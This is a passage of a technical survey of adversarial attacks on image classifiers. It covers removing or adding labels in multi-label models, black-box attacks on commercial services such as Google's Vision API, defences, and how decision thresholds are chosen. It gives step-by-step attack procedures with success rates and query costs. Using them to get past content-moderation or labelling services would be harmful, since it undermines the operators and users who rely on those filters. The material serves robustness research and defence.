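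Mahmood and Elhamifar found two problems with the obvious fix, which is to penalise changes to all the other labels, as the hinge loss above does. First, it leaves "vehicle" on after the attack removes "bicycle". Second, the part of the loss that removes the target label and the part that preserves the others often push the image in nearly opposite directions, probably because the classifier has learned to link the labels that the attacker is trying to separate.

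Their own attack, GMLA, deals with the two problems separately. It first extends the set of target labels, using a tree of concepts that they built from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations:

1. Start with the label to remove, such as "bicycle".
2. Add the more specific labels below it that are on. Removing "vehicle", for example, also means removing "car" and "truck".
3. Add each more general label above it, unless another label on the list still supports it. "Vehicle" goes if the bicycle was the only vehicle and stays if there is also a car.

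The paper's formal definition is looser than this procedure. It requires a general label that is on to have at least one specific label on below it, and a general label to be off if all the specific labels below it are off. These rules are equivalent, and neither forbids "car" without "vehicle", a case the search procedure does handle.

GMLA then removes from each step the part that points along g, the gradient of the loss on the labels to keep. For example, if the planned step is (3, 4) and g is (1, 0), the step becomes (0, 4). To a first approximation, this leaves the total loss on those labels unchanged, but the loss on one label can still rise while the loss on another falls.

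Protecting a label that is closely linked to the target requires a larger perturbation. Suppose the two labels' logits are linear in the pixels and their gradients are at an angle θ. The smallest perturbation that lowers the target's logit by a given amount without changing the other logit is 1/sin θ times as long as the smallest one when the other logit is allowed to change. That factor is 1 at 90°, 2 at 30° and 5.8 at 10°.

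Mahmood and Elhamifar compared GMLA with an attack that ignores the other labels and one that tries to keep them all fixed. The table gives their results for a single target label on ASL, a classifier named after its training loss. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.01, or about 2.5 of 255 colour steps. The other dataset, NUS-WIDE, contains photographs from the web. An attack was "consistent" if it changed the target and the resulting labels fitted the tree.

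| Attack | VOC: target changed | VOC: consistent | VOC: unrelated labels changed | NUS-WIDE: target changed | NUS-WIDE: consistent | NUS-WIDE: unrelated labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores other labels | 100% | 52.8% | 4.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| Keeps all others fixed | 100% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 100% | 35.5% | 0.7% |
| GMLA | 100% | 98.8% | 2.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 0.8% |

Attacks that tried to keep the other labels fixed produced less consistent output than attacks that ignored them. When an attack ignores the other labels, the learned links often lower "vehicle" along with "bicycle", which is what consistency requires. The two other classifiers tested showed the same pattern, and GMLA's lowest rate of consistent success on them was 84.9%.

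GMLA's advantage is partly built in, since the same tree defines both its targets and the measure of consistency. A defender could also check for inconsistencies that the tree doesn't capture. Van Thiel describes a detector by Stefano Melacci and co-authors that flags pictures whose labels rarely occur together, which a WordNet tree doesn't record. Any such detector is useful only if it seldom flags unaltered pictures.

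On Open Images, which has thousands of labels, the attack that keeps all non-target labels fixed failed as the number of targets grew, but GMLA still succeeded. With five targets, GMLA changed about six unrelated labels (0.06%), while the attack that ignores unrelated labels changed more than 80 (0.87%).

### Hiding every label and showing many

Some attacks target many labels instead of one. In 2021, Nan Zhou and co-authors defined the aim of hiding all labels, which leaves the threshold list empty. In *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues studied the opposite aim of putting as many labels as possible on the list.

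Liu and colleagues tested nine white-box attacks on ML-GCN, a classifier that explicitly models which labels occur together, and ML-LIW, their copy of Song and colleagues' network. The table shows how often three of the attacks put every label in the dataset on the list at once.

| Classifier and dataset | Number of labels | PGD | MI-FGSM | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC 2007 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
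| ML-GCN, COCO | 80 | 68.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 81 | 0% | 83.2% | 99.2% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2007 | 20 | 0% | 1.4% | 44.8% |
| ML-LIW, COCO | 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ML-LIW, NUS-WIDE | 81 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for ML-LIW make it look more robust than it is. On COCO and NUS-WIDE, ML-CW always got at least 65 labels onto the list but always left at least one off. The high success rates should also be read with caution, because Liu and colleagues don't compare the sizes of the perturbations. When Van Thiel used ML-CW to flip as many labels as possible, it changed some colour values by nearly a third of their full range.

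Attackers with much less access to the classifier can sometimes hide all labels too. In *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks that use only a classifier's inputs and outputs. Most of these hid every label in more than 60% of cases on ML-GCN and more than 30% on ML-LIW. They did poorly only at the "extreme" aim of reversing every decision, that is, hiding all the true labels and showing all the others. Even with white-box access, Song and colleagues' ML-CW reversed only 45% of the decisions on VOC 2007 when it targeted all 20, although it reversed 95% on VOC 2012.

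Emptying the list of predicted labels is easier than filling it, mainly because fewer labels have to change. The VOC 2007 pictures that Liu and colleagues attacked had 1.3 labels on average, so hiding all of them takes one or two changes, while showing all 20 takes almost 19. Removing a single label isn't necessarily easier than adding one. In Song and colleagues' tests, ML-CW needed a perturbation about a fifth smaller to remove "person" than to add "sheep", but Rank II needed a larger one to remove "person". The comparison is also imperfect because the two labels differ greatly in how common they are.

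The threshold affects how hard it is to remove a label compared with adding one. At 0.5, a present label that scores 0.95 and an absent one that scores 0.05 are both 2.94 logits from the threshold. At 0.3, removing the first takes a drop of 3.79 logits, while adding the second takes a rise of only 2.10. The classifier's training also matters. The two classifiers that van Thiel examined were more confident about present labels than absent ones, probably because their training loss gave extra weight to present labels. With classifiers like these, adding some wrong label may be easier than removing a given true one.

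### The most changes within a fixed budget

Van Thiel asked how many decisions an attacker can reverse, in either direction, within a set ℓ∞ budget. He started with MI-FGSM, using the usual cross-entropy loss and targeting all labels at once. This divides a small budget among too many labels. In one COCO picture, 14 of the 80 labels ended with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, so the attack had moved their scores a long way without reversing the decisions.

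The cause is how the loss weights the labels. For a label whose score p must fall, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is p, so a label at 0.95 gets 1.6 times the weight of one at 0.6. If the attacker minimises p itself, the gradient is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.5. The label at 0.95 then gets only a fifth of the weight of the one at 0.6, and the attack concentrates on labels close to the threshold.

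Van Thiel used this observation to design two attacks. SLAM blends the two losses and relies more on the cross-entropy when the budget is large enough to change many labels. CLASS uses only the cross-entropy but targets a subset of the labels, choosing those closest to the threshold and, optionally, those that tend to move together. The subset is about 1.66 times the number of labels expected to change, because the best attacks in his tests changed only about 60% of their targets. The table shows the average number of changed decisions, out of 80, for the ASL classifier on COCO.

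| ℓ∞ budget | Budget in colour steps | Ordinary MI-FGSM | SLAM | CLASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.003 | 0.8 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 20.4 |
| 0.006 | 1.5 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| 0.012 | 3.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 70.5 |

The largest gain, 131% for CLASS, comes at a budget of about a quarter of a colour step. An ordinary image file stores whole steps, so saving the picture would remove the attack by rounding every value back to the original. At budgets large enough for the changes to reliably survive rounding, the gains on this classifier are small. The gains continue at larger budgets on Query2Label, which is much harder to attack. At a budget of 0.012 on COCO, ordinary MI-FGSM changed 16.5 of Query2Label's decisions, SLAM changed 19.7 and CLASS changed 18.0.

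A COCO picture has between three and four true labels on average, so an attack that changes 40 decisions mostly adds wrong labels rather than removing true ones. The counts measure how badly an attacker can corrupt the output as a whole. An attack that favours labels near the threshold is a poor choice for hiding a label the classifier is sure about. In Van Thiel's tests of single labels, those with higher scores were less likely to fall below the threshold at a fixed budget. This held for all four combinations of classifier and dataset, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.54.

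### What makes a multi-label classifier attackable

Two theoretical papers use the same quantity, the largest number of decisions that a perturbation within the budget can reverse, and call it attackability. Finding it exactly is impractical because the number of possible sets of labels grows exponentially. Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, estimate it by adding one label at a time. At each step, their method picks from the labels with the smallest ratio

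|h_j| / ‖∇h_j‖

where h_j is the label's score relative to its threshold and ∇h_j is the gradient of that score. This is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to a boundary. It spares the researcher from running a separate attack for every candidate label. To build a set of five labels out of 20, the method runs four attacks instead of 94.

The same paper proves an upper limit on the damage. For the pictures in a given sample, the average loss under the worst attack is at most

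loss on unaltered pictures + C · ε

where ε is the ℓ2 budget. For a neural network, C is found by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input, and is never less than 1. With three layers that can each double a change, C is 8. For pictures outside the sample, the limit also grows with the rank of the weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions in which a layer's output can vary. These are upper limits, so a high value doesn't prove that a classifier is vulnerable.

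The limits suggest that a lower rank should make a classifier less attackable. Yang and colleagues penalised high rank during training and found that this reduced attackability more than adversarial training did, although a strong penalty also made the classifier less accurate on unaltered data. Their follow-up paper reports that, on VOC 2012, the strongest penalty cut the average number of reversed decisions from 10.8 to 4.9 out of 20.

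That follow-up, *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021), explains the role of linked labels. If the boundaries of two labels are at right angles, a perturbation that crosses one brings the picture no closer to the other. If they are parallel and on the same side of the picture, one perturbation can cross both. For a linear classifier, the paper multiplies the weight vectors of absent labels by −1, then measures this effect by the length of the longest sum that any subset of the labels' vectors can form. Two vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 2 if they point the same way and 1.41 if they are at right angles. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel out, so an attacker does best by using one alone, which gives a length of 1.

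Learning which labels go together makes a classifier more accurate, so making it more robust lowers its accuracy. The 2021 paper measured this drop on 966 mobile apps, labeled with the ways they can be used to spy on or harass people. Its method adds a training penalty for labels that an attack can change together.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average alignment of the boundaries (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.12 |
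| Micro-F1, unaltered apps | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Micro-F1, attacked apps | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Macro-F1, unaltered apps | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Macro-F1, attacked apps | 0.33 | 0.42 |

F1 combines the share of reported labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the classifier reports. Micro-F1 pools all decisions, while macro-F1 averages over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Macro-F1 on unaltered apps fell much more than micro-F1, so performance probably dropped most on the rare labels.

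Attackability in this sense is a poor measure of how easily an attacker can hide one label and keep the rest. Aligned boundaries make it easier to change many decisions at once but harder to remove "bicycle" while keeping "person", because the perturbation has to separate two scores that tend to move together.

### Tests on newer models

Most of these results are for classifiers from 2021 or earlier, including ML-GCN, ASL and Query2Label, which recent attack papers often still use. For example, Chen and colleagues reported their 2025 results on ML-GCN and ML-LIW.

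*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) comes closer to current practice. It tested versions of CLIP that had been adversarially trained on small single-label pictures. CLIP scores how well a text matches a picture, so it can tag pictures with labels it was never specifically trained on. The paper used Carlini–Wagner attacks on several labels at once in COCO pictures, and its own training method gave the best precision and recall at all three attack strengths. But it computed both measures from the top three labels, so the test measures how well true labels hold their rank, not whether their scores stay above a threshold.

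Newer attacks also need less computation or less access to the classifier. A universal perturbation for a chosen set of labels normally requires a separate search for each set. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) avoids this by learning one perturbation per label and how to combine them, after finding that simple combinations fail. *MLA-CoE* (2026) attacks multi-label classifiers using only the labels they return.

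## Removing labels when only the returned scores or labels are visible

An attacker using a commercial labelling service can't compute the gradients that kFool uses. They can only submit images and read the returned lists of labels and scores. The target label's score can guide the attack while the label is on the list, but the attacker can't see the score once the label drops off.

### What a shortened list hides

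When a service returns only its highest-scoring labels, an attacker can still infer that no missing label scores higher than the lowest one listed. If all labels' scores sum to one, a missing label's score also can't exceed one minus the sum of the listed scores. For example, if the listed scores are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, a missing label can score at most 0.05.

This upper limit can be nearly useless. In Google's sample response for a street scene, the last two labels are "Night" at 0.804 and "Alley" at 0.713. If an attacker removes "Alley" and no other label replaces it, the new list shows only that "Alley" scores at most 0.804, which is higher than its score before the attack.

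The attacker therefore can't easily build in a safety margin against resizing or JPEG compression. An attacker with their own account can get around this by requesting a longer list, as Google's Vision API allows, and tracking the label after it has left the victim's shorter list.

In score suppression, the attacker may see the score throughout the attack. If Rekognition returns all labels scored 55% or higher, and the victim's software acts only on those scored 80% or higher, the attacker can watch the score fall below 80%.

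### The partial-information setting

Ilyas and colleagues designed their partial-information attack to bring a chosen label into first place, which is the reverse of removal. The chosen label is usually missing from the original picture's list, so the attacker has no score to raise. The attack therefore starts from a different picture:

1. Take a picture that already has the chosen label, such as a photograph of a dog.
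2. Blend it towards the original picture as far as possible without losing the label from the list.
3. Change the result slightly to raise the label's score.
4. Repeat the blending and the score-raising until the picture is within the budget of the original and the chosen label is first.

To find which changes raise the score, the attacker submits two copies of the picture, one with a random noise pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compares the returned scores. Averaging the results over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient.

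If the service returns no scores, the attacker can use the label's rank in the list instead. The attack makes 50 noisy copies of the picture and averages the label's rank over them. The same idea could work for removal. If "tulip" is on the list for 40 noisy copies of one version of a picture but only 15 of another, the second version is probably closer to losing the label.

Ilyas and colleagues tested three levels of access on Inception-v3, with randomly chosen ImageNet labels and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

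| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the last visible score multiplied the number of queries by about 54. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for Clarifai, another commercial classifier, attacking one picture with 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500, compared with less than $30 when every score is visible.

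Removal should need fewer queries than this. The target label is visible from the start, and any other label may take its place.

### Four attacks on Google's Vision API

Between 2018 and 2022, four papers tested attacks on Google's label detection. Ilyas and colleagues published one example, a photograph of skiers that they altered until the service's first label was "dog". The service returned nine labels for the altered photograph, including "dog" at 91%, "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%. The attack also removed "skiing" and "ski", two correct labels that the service had returned for the original, although it was not designed to do so.

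*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduces SimBA, an attack aimed directly at removing a label. SimBA takes a small step in a random direction and keeps it if the returned score falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite direction, and if that also fails, it moves on to a new one. Each direction is orthogonal to all earlier ones, so the steps never cancel out. After T steps of length ε, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is at most ε√T.

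In the Google test, the goal was to remove all three of the original picture's highest-scoring labels. SimBA minimised the highest score any of them still had.

This loss works well when the classifier returns only a shortened list of scores. A label that has left the list can't score higher than one still on it, so the attacker can see the highest of the three scores as long as at least one of the three labels remains. The attacker couldn't compute the average of the three scores once any of the labels had left the list.

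However, the loss ignores progress on the other two labels. In one published example, a picture of camera equipment, the top three labels were "camera accessory" at 87%, "product" at 82% and "hardware" at 67%. A step that removed "hardware" but left "camera accessory" at 87% would not lower the loss, so SimBA would reject it.

After the attack on this picture, the list began with "weapon" and "gun", both at 94%, up from 53% and 61% for the original. "Optical instrument", originally in fourth place, was still listed at 59%, so a search for that term would still find the picture.

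SimBA succeeded on 70% of 50 randomly chosen images within 5,000 calls, which cost $7.50 at the time. A comparison attack that uses only labels succeeded on 25%.

*Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) has the same aim and uses the same loss, also on 50 pictures. Its attack, PPBA, searches only among smooth, low-frequency patterns, which reduces the number of dimensions for ResNet-50 from 150,528 to 1,500. PPBA also favours steps similar to those that have already lowered the loss. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, it succeeded on 84% of the pictures, and the successful attacks took an average of 314 queries.

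The gap between 84% and 70% amounts to seven pictures, and the two papers used different random samples and different limits on the perturbations. Li and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50 is more informative because both attacks had 2,000 queries and an ℓ2 budget of 5. SimBA's low-frequency version changed the top label in 87.0% of cases, compared with 84.8% for PPBA, but PPBA needed fewer queries per success, with an average of 430 compared with 604.

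*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports a 91% success rate on 100 pictures with an average of 2.9 queries. The attacker computes each perturbation on 20 classifiers of their own and uses the service's response to adjust the weight of each one. Most of the computation therefore happens on the attacker's computer, where preparing one query took about 18 seconds.

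Cai and colleagues counted any change of the top label as a success, even if the top two labels only swapped places. Their 91% success rate therefore can't be compared with the rates for SimBA and PPBA, which had to remove three labels.

| Attack | Aim | Pictures | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | make "dog" the top label | 1 | yes | not given |
| SimBA | remove the original top three labels | 50 | 70% | at most 5,000 |
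| PPBA | remove the original top three labels | 50 | 84% | 314 on average, successes only |
| Cai and colleagues | change the top label | 100 | 91% | 2.9 on average |

Each team tested Google's service as it was at the time, so these results don't show how often the attacks would succeed against it now.

### GSBA^K: following the boundary of the top k

Reza and colleagues' attack, GSBA^K, needs the scores of all labels. It is guided by the margin

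F = (k-th highest score among the wrong labels) − (highest score among the true labels)

F turns positive once every true label has left the top k. The attack looks for the point closest to the original picture at which F is zero:

1. Add 30 random low-frequency noise patterns to the picture, one at a time, and record how much each changes F.
2. Multiply each pattern by its change in F and add up the results. The sum points roughly in the direction in which F rises fastest.
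3. Take a step in that direction, and repeat from the start until F is positive.
4. Move back towards the original picture, halving the interval each time, until the picture is almost exactly on the boundary.
5. Estimate the direction again at the boundary, then search along a semicircle for another boundary point that is closer to the original. Repeat until the queries run out.

F is zero at the boundary, so its value after adding a noise pattern equals the change in F. If one pattern gives an F of 0.02 and another gives −0.03, the attack adds 0.02 times the first pattern and subtracts 0.03 times the second.

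The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The removal columns use an ℓ2 budget of 2. The last column shows a replacement attack with a budget of 4 and 40,000 queries.

| k | Removal, 1,000 queries | Removal, 5,000 queries | Removal, 30,000 queries | Replacement, 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 85.3% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 68.7% | 97.2% | 92.0% |
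| 3 | 17.3% | 62.6% | 93.9% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 55.6% | 92.6% | 63.4% |

With 5,000 queries, removing the true label from the top four succeeded about 30 percentage points less often than changing the top label, but with 30,000 queries the difference was less than seven points. For lists this short, adding labels mainly increases the number of queries needed for removal.

A longer list lowers the success rate much more for replacing the top labels with chosen ones than for removing the true label. With a budget of 4 and 20,000 queries for both aims, GSBA^K removed the true label from first place in 100% of pictures and put a chosen label there in 92.2%. For the top four labels, the rates were 98.9% and 39.2%.

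For comparison, Reza and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a 2020 method that changes random square blocks of the picture and keeps the changes that help. With 5,000 queries and a budget of 2, it removed the true label from the top four in 37.4% of pictures, compared with 55.6% for GSBA^K. With 1,000 queries, Square Attack did slightly better (14.3% compared with 12.4%). GSBA^K uses many of its early queries to estimate directions, which may explain why it needs more queries to pull ahead.

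Reza and colleagues also tested longer lists, but counted an attack as successful only if it removed every label on the original list. With an ℓ2 budget of 20, the success rate was 99% at k = 5, 71% at k = 20 and 30% at k = 50. An attacker who wants to remove only one of those labels should succeed more often.

GSBA^K couldn't run unchanged on a service that returns exactly k labels. For a picture with one true label, the attacker never sees both scores in F at once. While the true label is on the list, the k-th wrong label is in place k + 1, so its score is hidden. Once the true label drops off the list, the k-th wrong label takes the last place, but the true label's score is hidden. A list of k + 1 labels would mostly solve this, because near the boundary the two labels usually hold places k and k + 1.

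The finished pictures also stay close to the boundary. In one example, Reza and colleagues removed "cicada" from ResNet-50's top four, and it came fifth, after dragonfly, damselfly, lacewing and fly. They show 24 such results for photographs of a cicada and a redshank (a wading bird), on three networks and with k from 1 to 4. In every one, the true label ranks immediately below the top k. Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, GSBA^K looks for the smallest perturbation, so it doesn't push the label further down than necessary. Rounding the colour values to save the picture could bring the label back, so an attacker who needs a lasting removal would have to accept a larger perturbation.

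Training for robustness slowed the attack but rarely stopped it. Reza and colleagues attacked three ResNet-50 networks trained to be more robust, for example on stylised pictures. With 5,000 queries and a budget of 2, the attack removed the true label from the top four on between 33% and 47% of 100 pictures, compared with 55.6% for the ordinary network. With 30,000 queries, it succeeded on between 85% and 95%, about the same as the ordinary network's 92.6%. It also succeeded on 86% and 80% of pictures against two other networks, which their developers had trained on adversarial examples.

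### Hiding one label without seeing any scores

*MLA-CoE* covers multi-label classifiers that return only their labels. The attacker wants to hide one label and leave every other decision unchanged. The attacker therefore learns only whether each query returns exactly the desired list of labels.

The attack starts with a large change that already works and then undoes as much of it as possible:

1. Find the object with an object detector trained on other pictures, and blur that part of the picture heavily.
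2. Check the returned labels. If other labels have disappeared too, restore the parts of the picture that belong to them.
3. Move the picture back towards the original until the target label is about to return.
4. Divide the changed colour values into 1,000 groups. In each group, undo about three quarters of the changes, chosen at random, and accept the result only if the list is still the desired one.
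5. Divide the remaining changes into 50 groups and use an evolutionary search on each, which tries out variations and keeps those that make the perturbation smaller without changing the list.

If blurring fails, the attack can blur the whole picture and paste in patches that produce the labels it has to keep.

The tests used 100 pictures from each of two PASCAL VOC datasets. Each picture had at least two labels, and the attack had to hide one, picked at random, within 10,000 queries. ML-LBA and ML-BA are earlier label-only attacks by Kong and co-authors.

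| Classifier and dataset | MLA-CoE | ML-LBA | ML-BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC 2007 | 81% | 41% | 22% |
| ML-GCN, VOC 2012 | 91% | 51% | 35% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2007 | 66% | 33% | 14% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2012 | 73% | 30% | 21% |

All three attacks started from the same kind of blurred picture, so MLA-CoE's lead comes from how it shrinks the perturbation. It undoes most of the changes before the evolutionary search. Without this step, its success rate fell by 8 and 14 percentage points on ML-LIW, and by 3 and 4 points on ML-GCN.

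MLA-CoE has a generous ℓ2 limit of 38.8 for pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, which allows a typical change of 5% of the full range in every colour value. GSBA^K's limit of 2 on smaller pictures allows about 0.5%. MLA-CoE's successful perturbations were well below its limit, with average ℓ2 sizes between 13.5 and 18.6, but the largest change to any single colour value averaged about half the full range.

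These changes are also left over from a blur applied to the object. If the blur still hides most of a small dog, the classifier may be right to drop the label "dog". The success rates include any such pictures, so they may overstate how often the attack removes the label of an object that people can still recognise.

### Rounding, disturbing or withholding the scores

An operator can make score-based attacks harder by changing the scores the service returns. For example, if each of SimBA's steps lowers the target label's score by 0.002 and the service rounds scores to whole percentages, most steps seem to have no effect and SimBA rejects them.

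The attacker can respond to rounding by taking longer steps, which makes the perturbation larger but doesn't require more queries. Guo and colleagues found that the score falls almost linearly with the length of the step, so a step five times as long would lower it by about one percentage point, enough to show up after rounding. The attacker would need only a fifth as many steps for the same total drop, but the limit on the perturbation's size, ε√T, would be √5, or about 2.2, times as high.

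If the service adds random noise to the scores, the attacker can reduce it to a tenth by averaging 100 responses, but this takes 100 times as many queries. If the service adds the same noise whenever it receives the same picture, the attacker can average over slightly different versions of the picture instead.

Even if an operator withholds the scores entirely, an attacker can switch to a label-only method. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack succeeded in 90% of cases, although it needed millions of queries. MLA-CoE hid a label in 66% to 91% of pictures with 10,000 queries and a larger budget. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so a defence that changes them but returns the correct labels can't reduce the success rate below what a label-only attack achieves.

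A defence that works against top-label attacks may still fail to prevent label removal. An attacker trying to change the top label tracks the gap between the scores of the true label and its closest competitor, while one trying to remove the true label from the top five tracks the gap between it and the fifth-best wrong label. If the service disguises only the two highest scores, the attacker may still be able to use the others to guide removal from the top five. Researchers therefore have to test a defence against top-five removal directly to find out whether it prevents it.

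Changing the scores also affects honest customers, who may apply their own thresholds to those scores. For example, rounding a label's score from 54.6% to 55% adds that label to the results of a customer whose threshold is 55%.

Reza and colleagues suggest a different defence, restricting queries near the decision boundary. GSBA^K and MLA-CoE both send thousands of nearly identical pictures, a pattern an operator could look for. It would be much harder to spot an attacker who prepares the perturbation on their own classifiers, as Cai and colleagues did, and sends only about three pictures to the service.

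## How thresholds and list lengths are chosen

If an attacker pushes a label's score down to 0.3, the label drops off the list when the operator's threshold is 0.5 but stays on it when the threshold is 0.1. Some operators keep the default threshold. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that the default of 0.5 is probably not the best one for a given task. Operators who choose their own threshold can base it on how harmful each kind of mistake is, on a quality measure or on an error rate they can tolerate.

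### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose a label is present with probability p. Reporting it risks a false alarm, which has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP. Leaving it out risks a miss, which has an expected cost of p · c_FN. Reporting the label is at least as cheap when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10. It is 0.5 only if the two mistakes are equally bad. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version in which correct decisions can have bad consequences too. It can therefore be right to act on the less likely possibility, for example by refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

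The threshold can also differ between inputs. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a payment of x dollars costs x if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud is at least

(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The fraud-score threshold is 0.40 for a $10 payment, 0.15 for $100 and 0.04 for $1,000, so a fraudster has to push the score much lower to get a large payment approved than a small one.

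Comparing classifiers by accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally harmful, as *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out. In medicine, missing a disease often does far more harm than treating a patient unnecessarily.

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that an operator who sees only the score does best to calibrate it and then apply the cost threshold. Moving the threshold works equally well if the chance of the label never falls as the score rises. For example, if 10% of the pictures that score 0.3 have the label, an operator who wants a probability threshold of 0.1 can either rescale 0.3 to 0.1 or set the threshold on the raw score at 0.3.

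Neither correction helps when pictures have the same score but different chances of containing the label. Suppose half the pictures that score 0.2 have a 5% chance and half have a 35% chance. The score is calibrated because their average chance is 20%, and all these pictures pass a threshold of 0.1. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, reporting the label for a picture with a 5% chance gives an average loss of 0.95, while leaving it out would give 0.45.

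Calibration also fails under attack. A calibrated "gory" score of 0.05 normally means a 5% chance that the picture is gory, but a gory picture is still gory after an attacker lowers its score to 0.05. A threshold that minimises the harm from errors on ordinary pictures may therefore be far from the best one when some pictures come from attackers.

The cost rule treats each decision separately. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes this from cases where the operator can act on only a fixed number of inputs. For example, moderators who can review 200 pictures a day might take the 200 with the highest "gory" scores, which makes the threshold the 200th-highest score that day. An attacker could then keep a picture out of review without changing it, by uploading enough others that score higher.

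### Maximising F1

An operator who can't put a price on mistakes may choose the threshold that gives the best F1. For one label,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the correct reports, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. The denominator equals the number of pictures that have the label plus the number for which the classifier reports it.

Suppose the operator reports the label for one more picture, and the label is correct with probability p. On average, the numerator of F1 grows by 2p and the denominator by 1. This raises F1 only if p is greater than half its current value, so the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this for calibrated probabilities in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

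For example, there might be five groups of 1,000 pictures each, where a picture's probability of having the label is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on its group. In total, 2,700 pictures would have the label.

| Lowest probability reported | Pictures reported | Correct reports | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 0.81 |
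| 0.3 | 4,000 | 2,600 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 2,700 | 0.70 |

The best F1 is 0.81, so the threshold is half that, or about 0.40. This lies between the last group worth reporting and the first one that isn't. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this rule never gives a threshold above 0.5.

Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, show that maximising F1 is the same as minimising costs, but with costs that the operator doesn't know in advance. Setting half the best F1 equal to the cost threshold reveals them:

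c_FN / c_FP = (2 − F1) / F1

An operator who picks the threshold that maximizes F1 is treating a miss as about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm if the best F1 is 0.81, and 9 times as bad if it is 0.2. A worse classifier therefore gets a lower threshold, even though the actual harm from each kind of error hasn't changed.

In the extreme case, a classifier has learned nothing about a label and gives every picture the same score, the label's overall frequency b. If it reports the label for c of n pictures, the expected F1 is 2bc/(bn + c). This rises with c, so reporting the label for every picture maximizes the expected F1.

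Lipton and colleagues assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles, using thresholds chosen to maximise macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the terms. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.92 and the threshold 0.46. For "Platypus", the best F1 was about 0.0005 and the threshold about 0.0002, and the system assigned several such rare terms to more than a third of the test articles. An attacker would find it very hard to push a label's score below a threshold that low, but the label's presence on the list gives almost no information about the article.

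Maximising micro-F1, which pools all the decisions, did not cause this problem. A rare term's score then has to exceed half the pooled F1, and a classifier that has no information about the term scores it far below that.

The F1 rule also makes a picture's labels depend on the other pictures in the batch. A label with a probability of 0.1 is worth reporting if that probability is the highest in the batch. If many other pictures all have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same label is left off the list.

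### Fixing the false-positive rate

An operator who can tolerate a certain rate of false alarms needs a sample of pictures known not to have the label. With n such negatives and a target rate α, the operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at place

r = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

as the threshold, reporting the label only for scores above it. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, prove that this keeps the false-positive rate (FPR) at or below α on average over random samples, provided that future negatives come from the same source. Face-recognition systems can use pairs of images of different people as negatives, and researchers who attack such systems often inherit a threshold set this way.

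At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold depends on only a few pictures. With 10,000 negatives, r is 9,991, so only nine score higher. The last column of the table gives the range that contains the true FPR for 95% of samples, assuming no two scores are equal.

| Known negatives | Negatives above the threshold | 95% range of the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
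| 100,000 | 99 | 0.08% to 0.12% |
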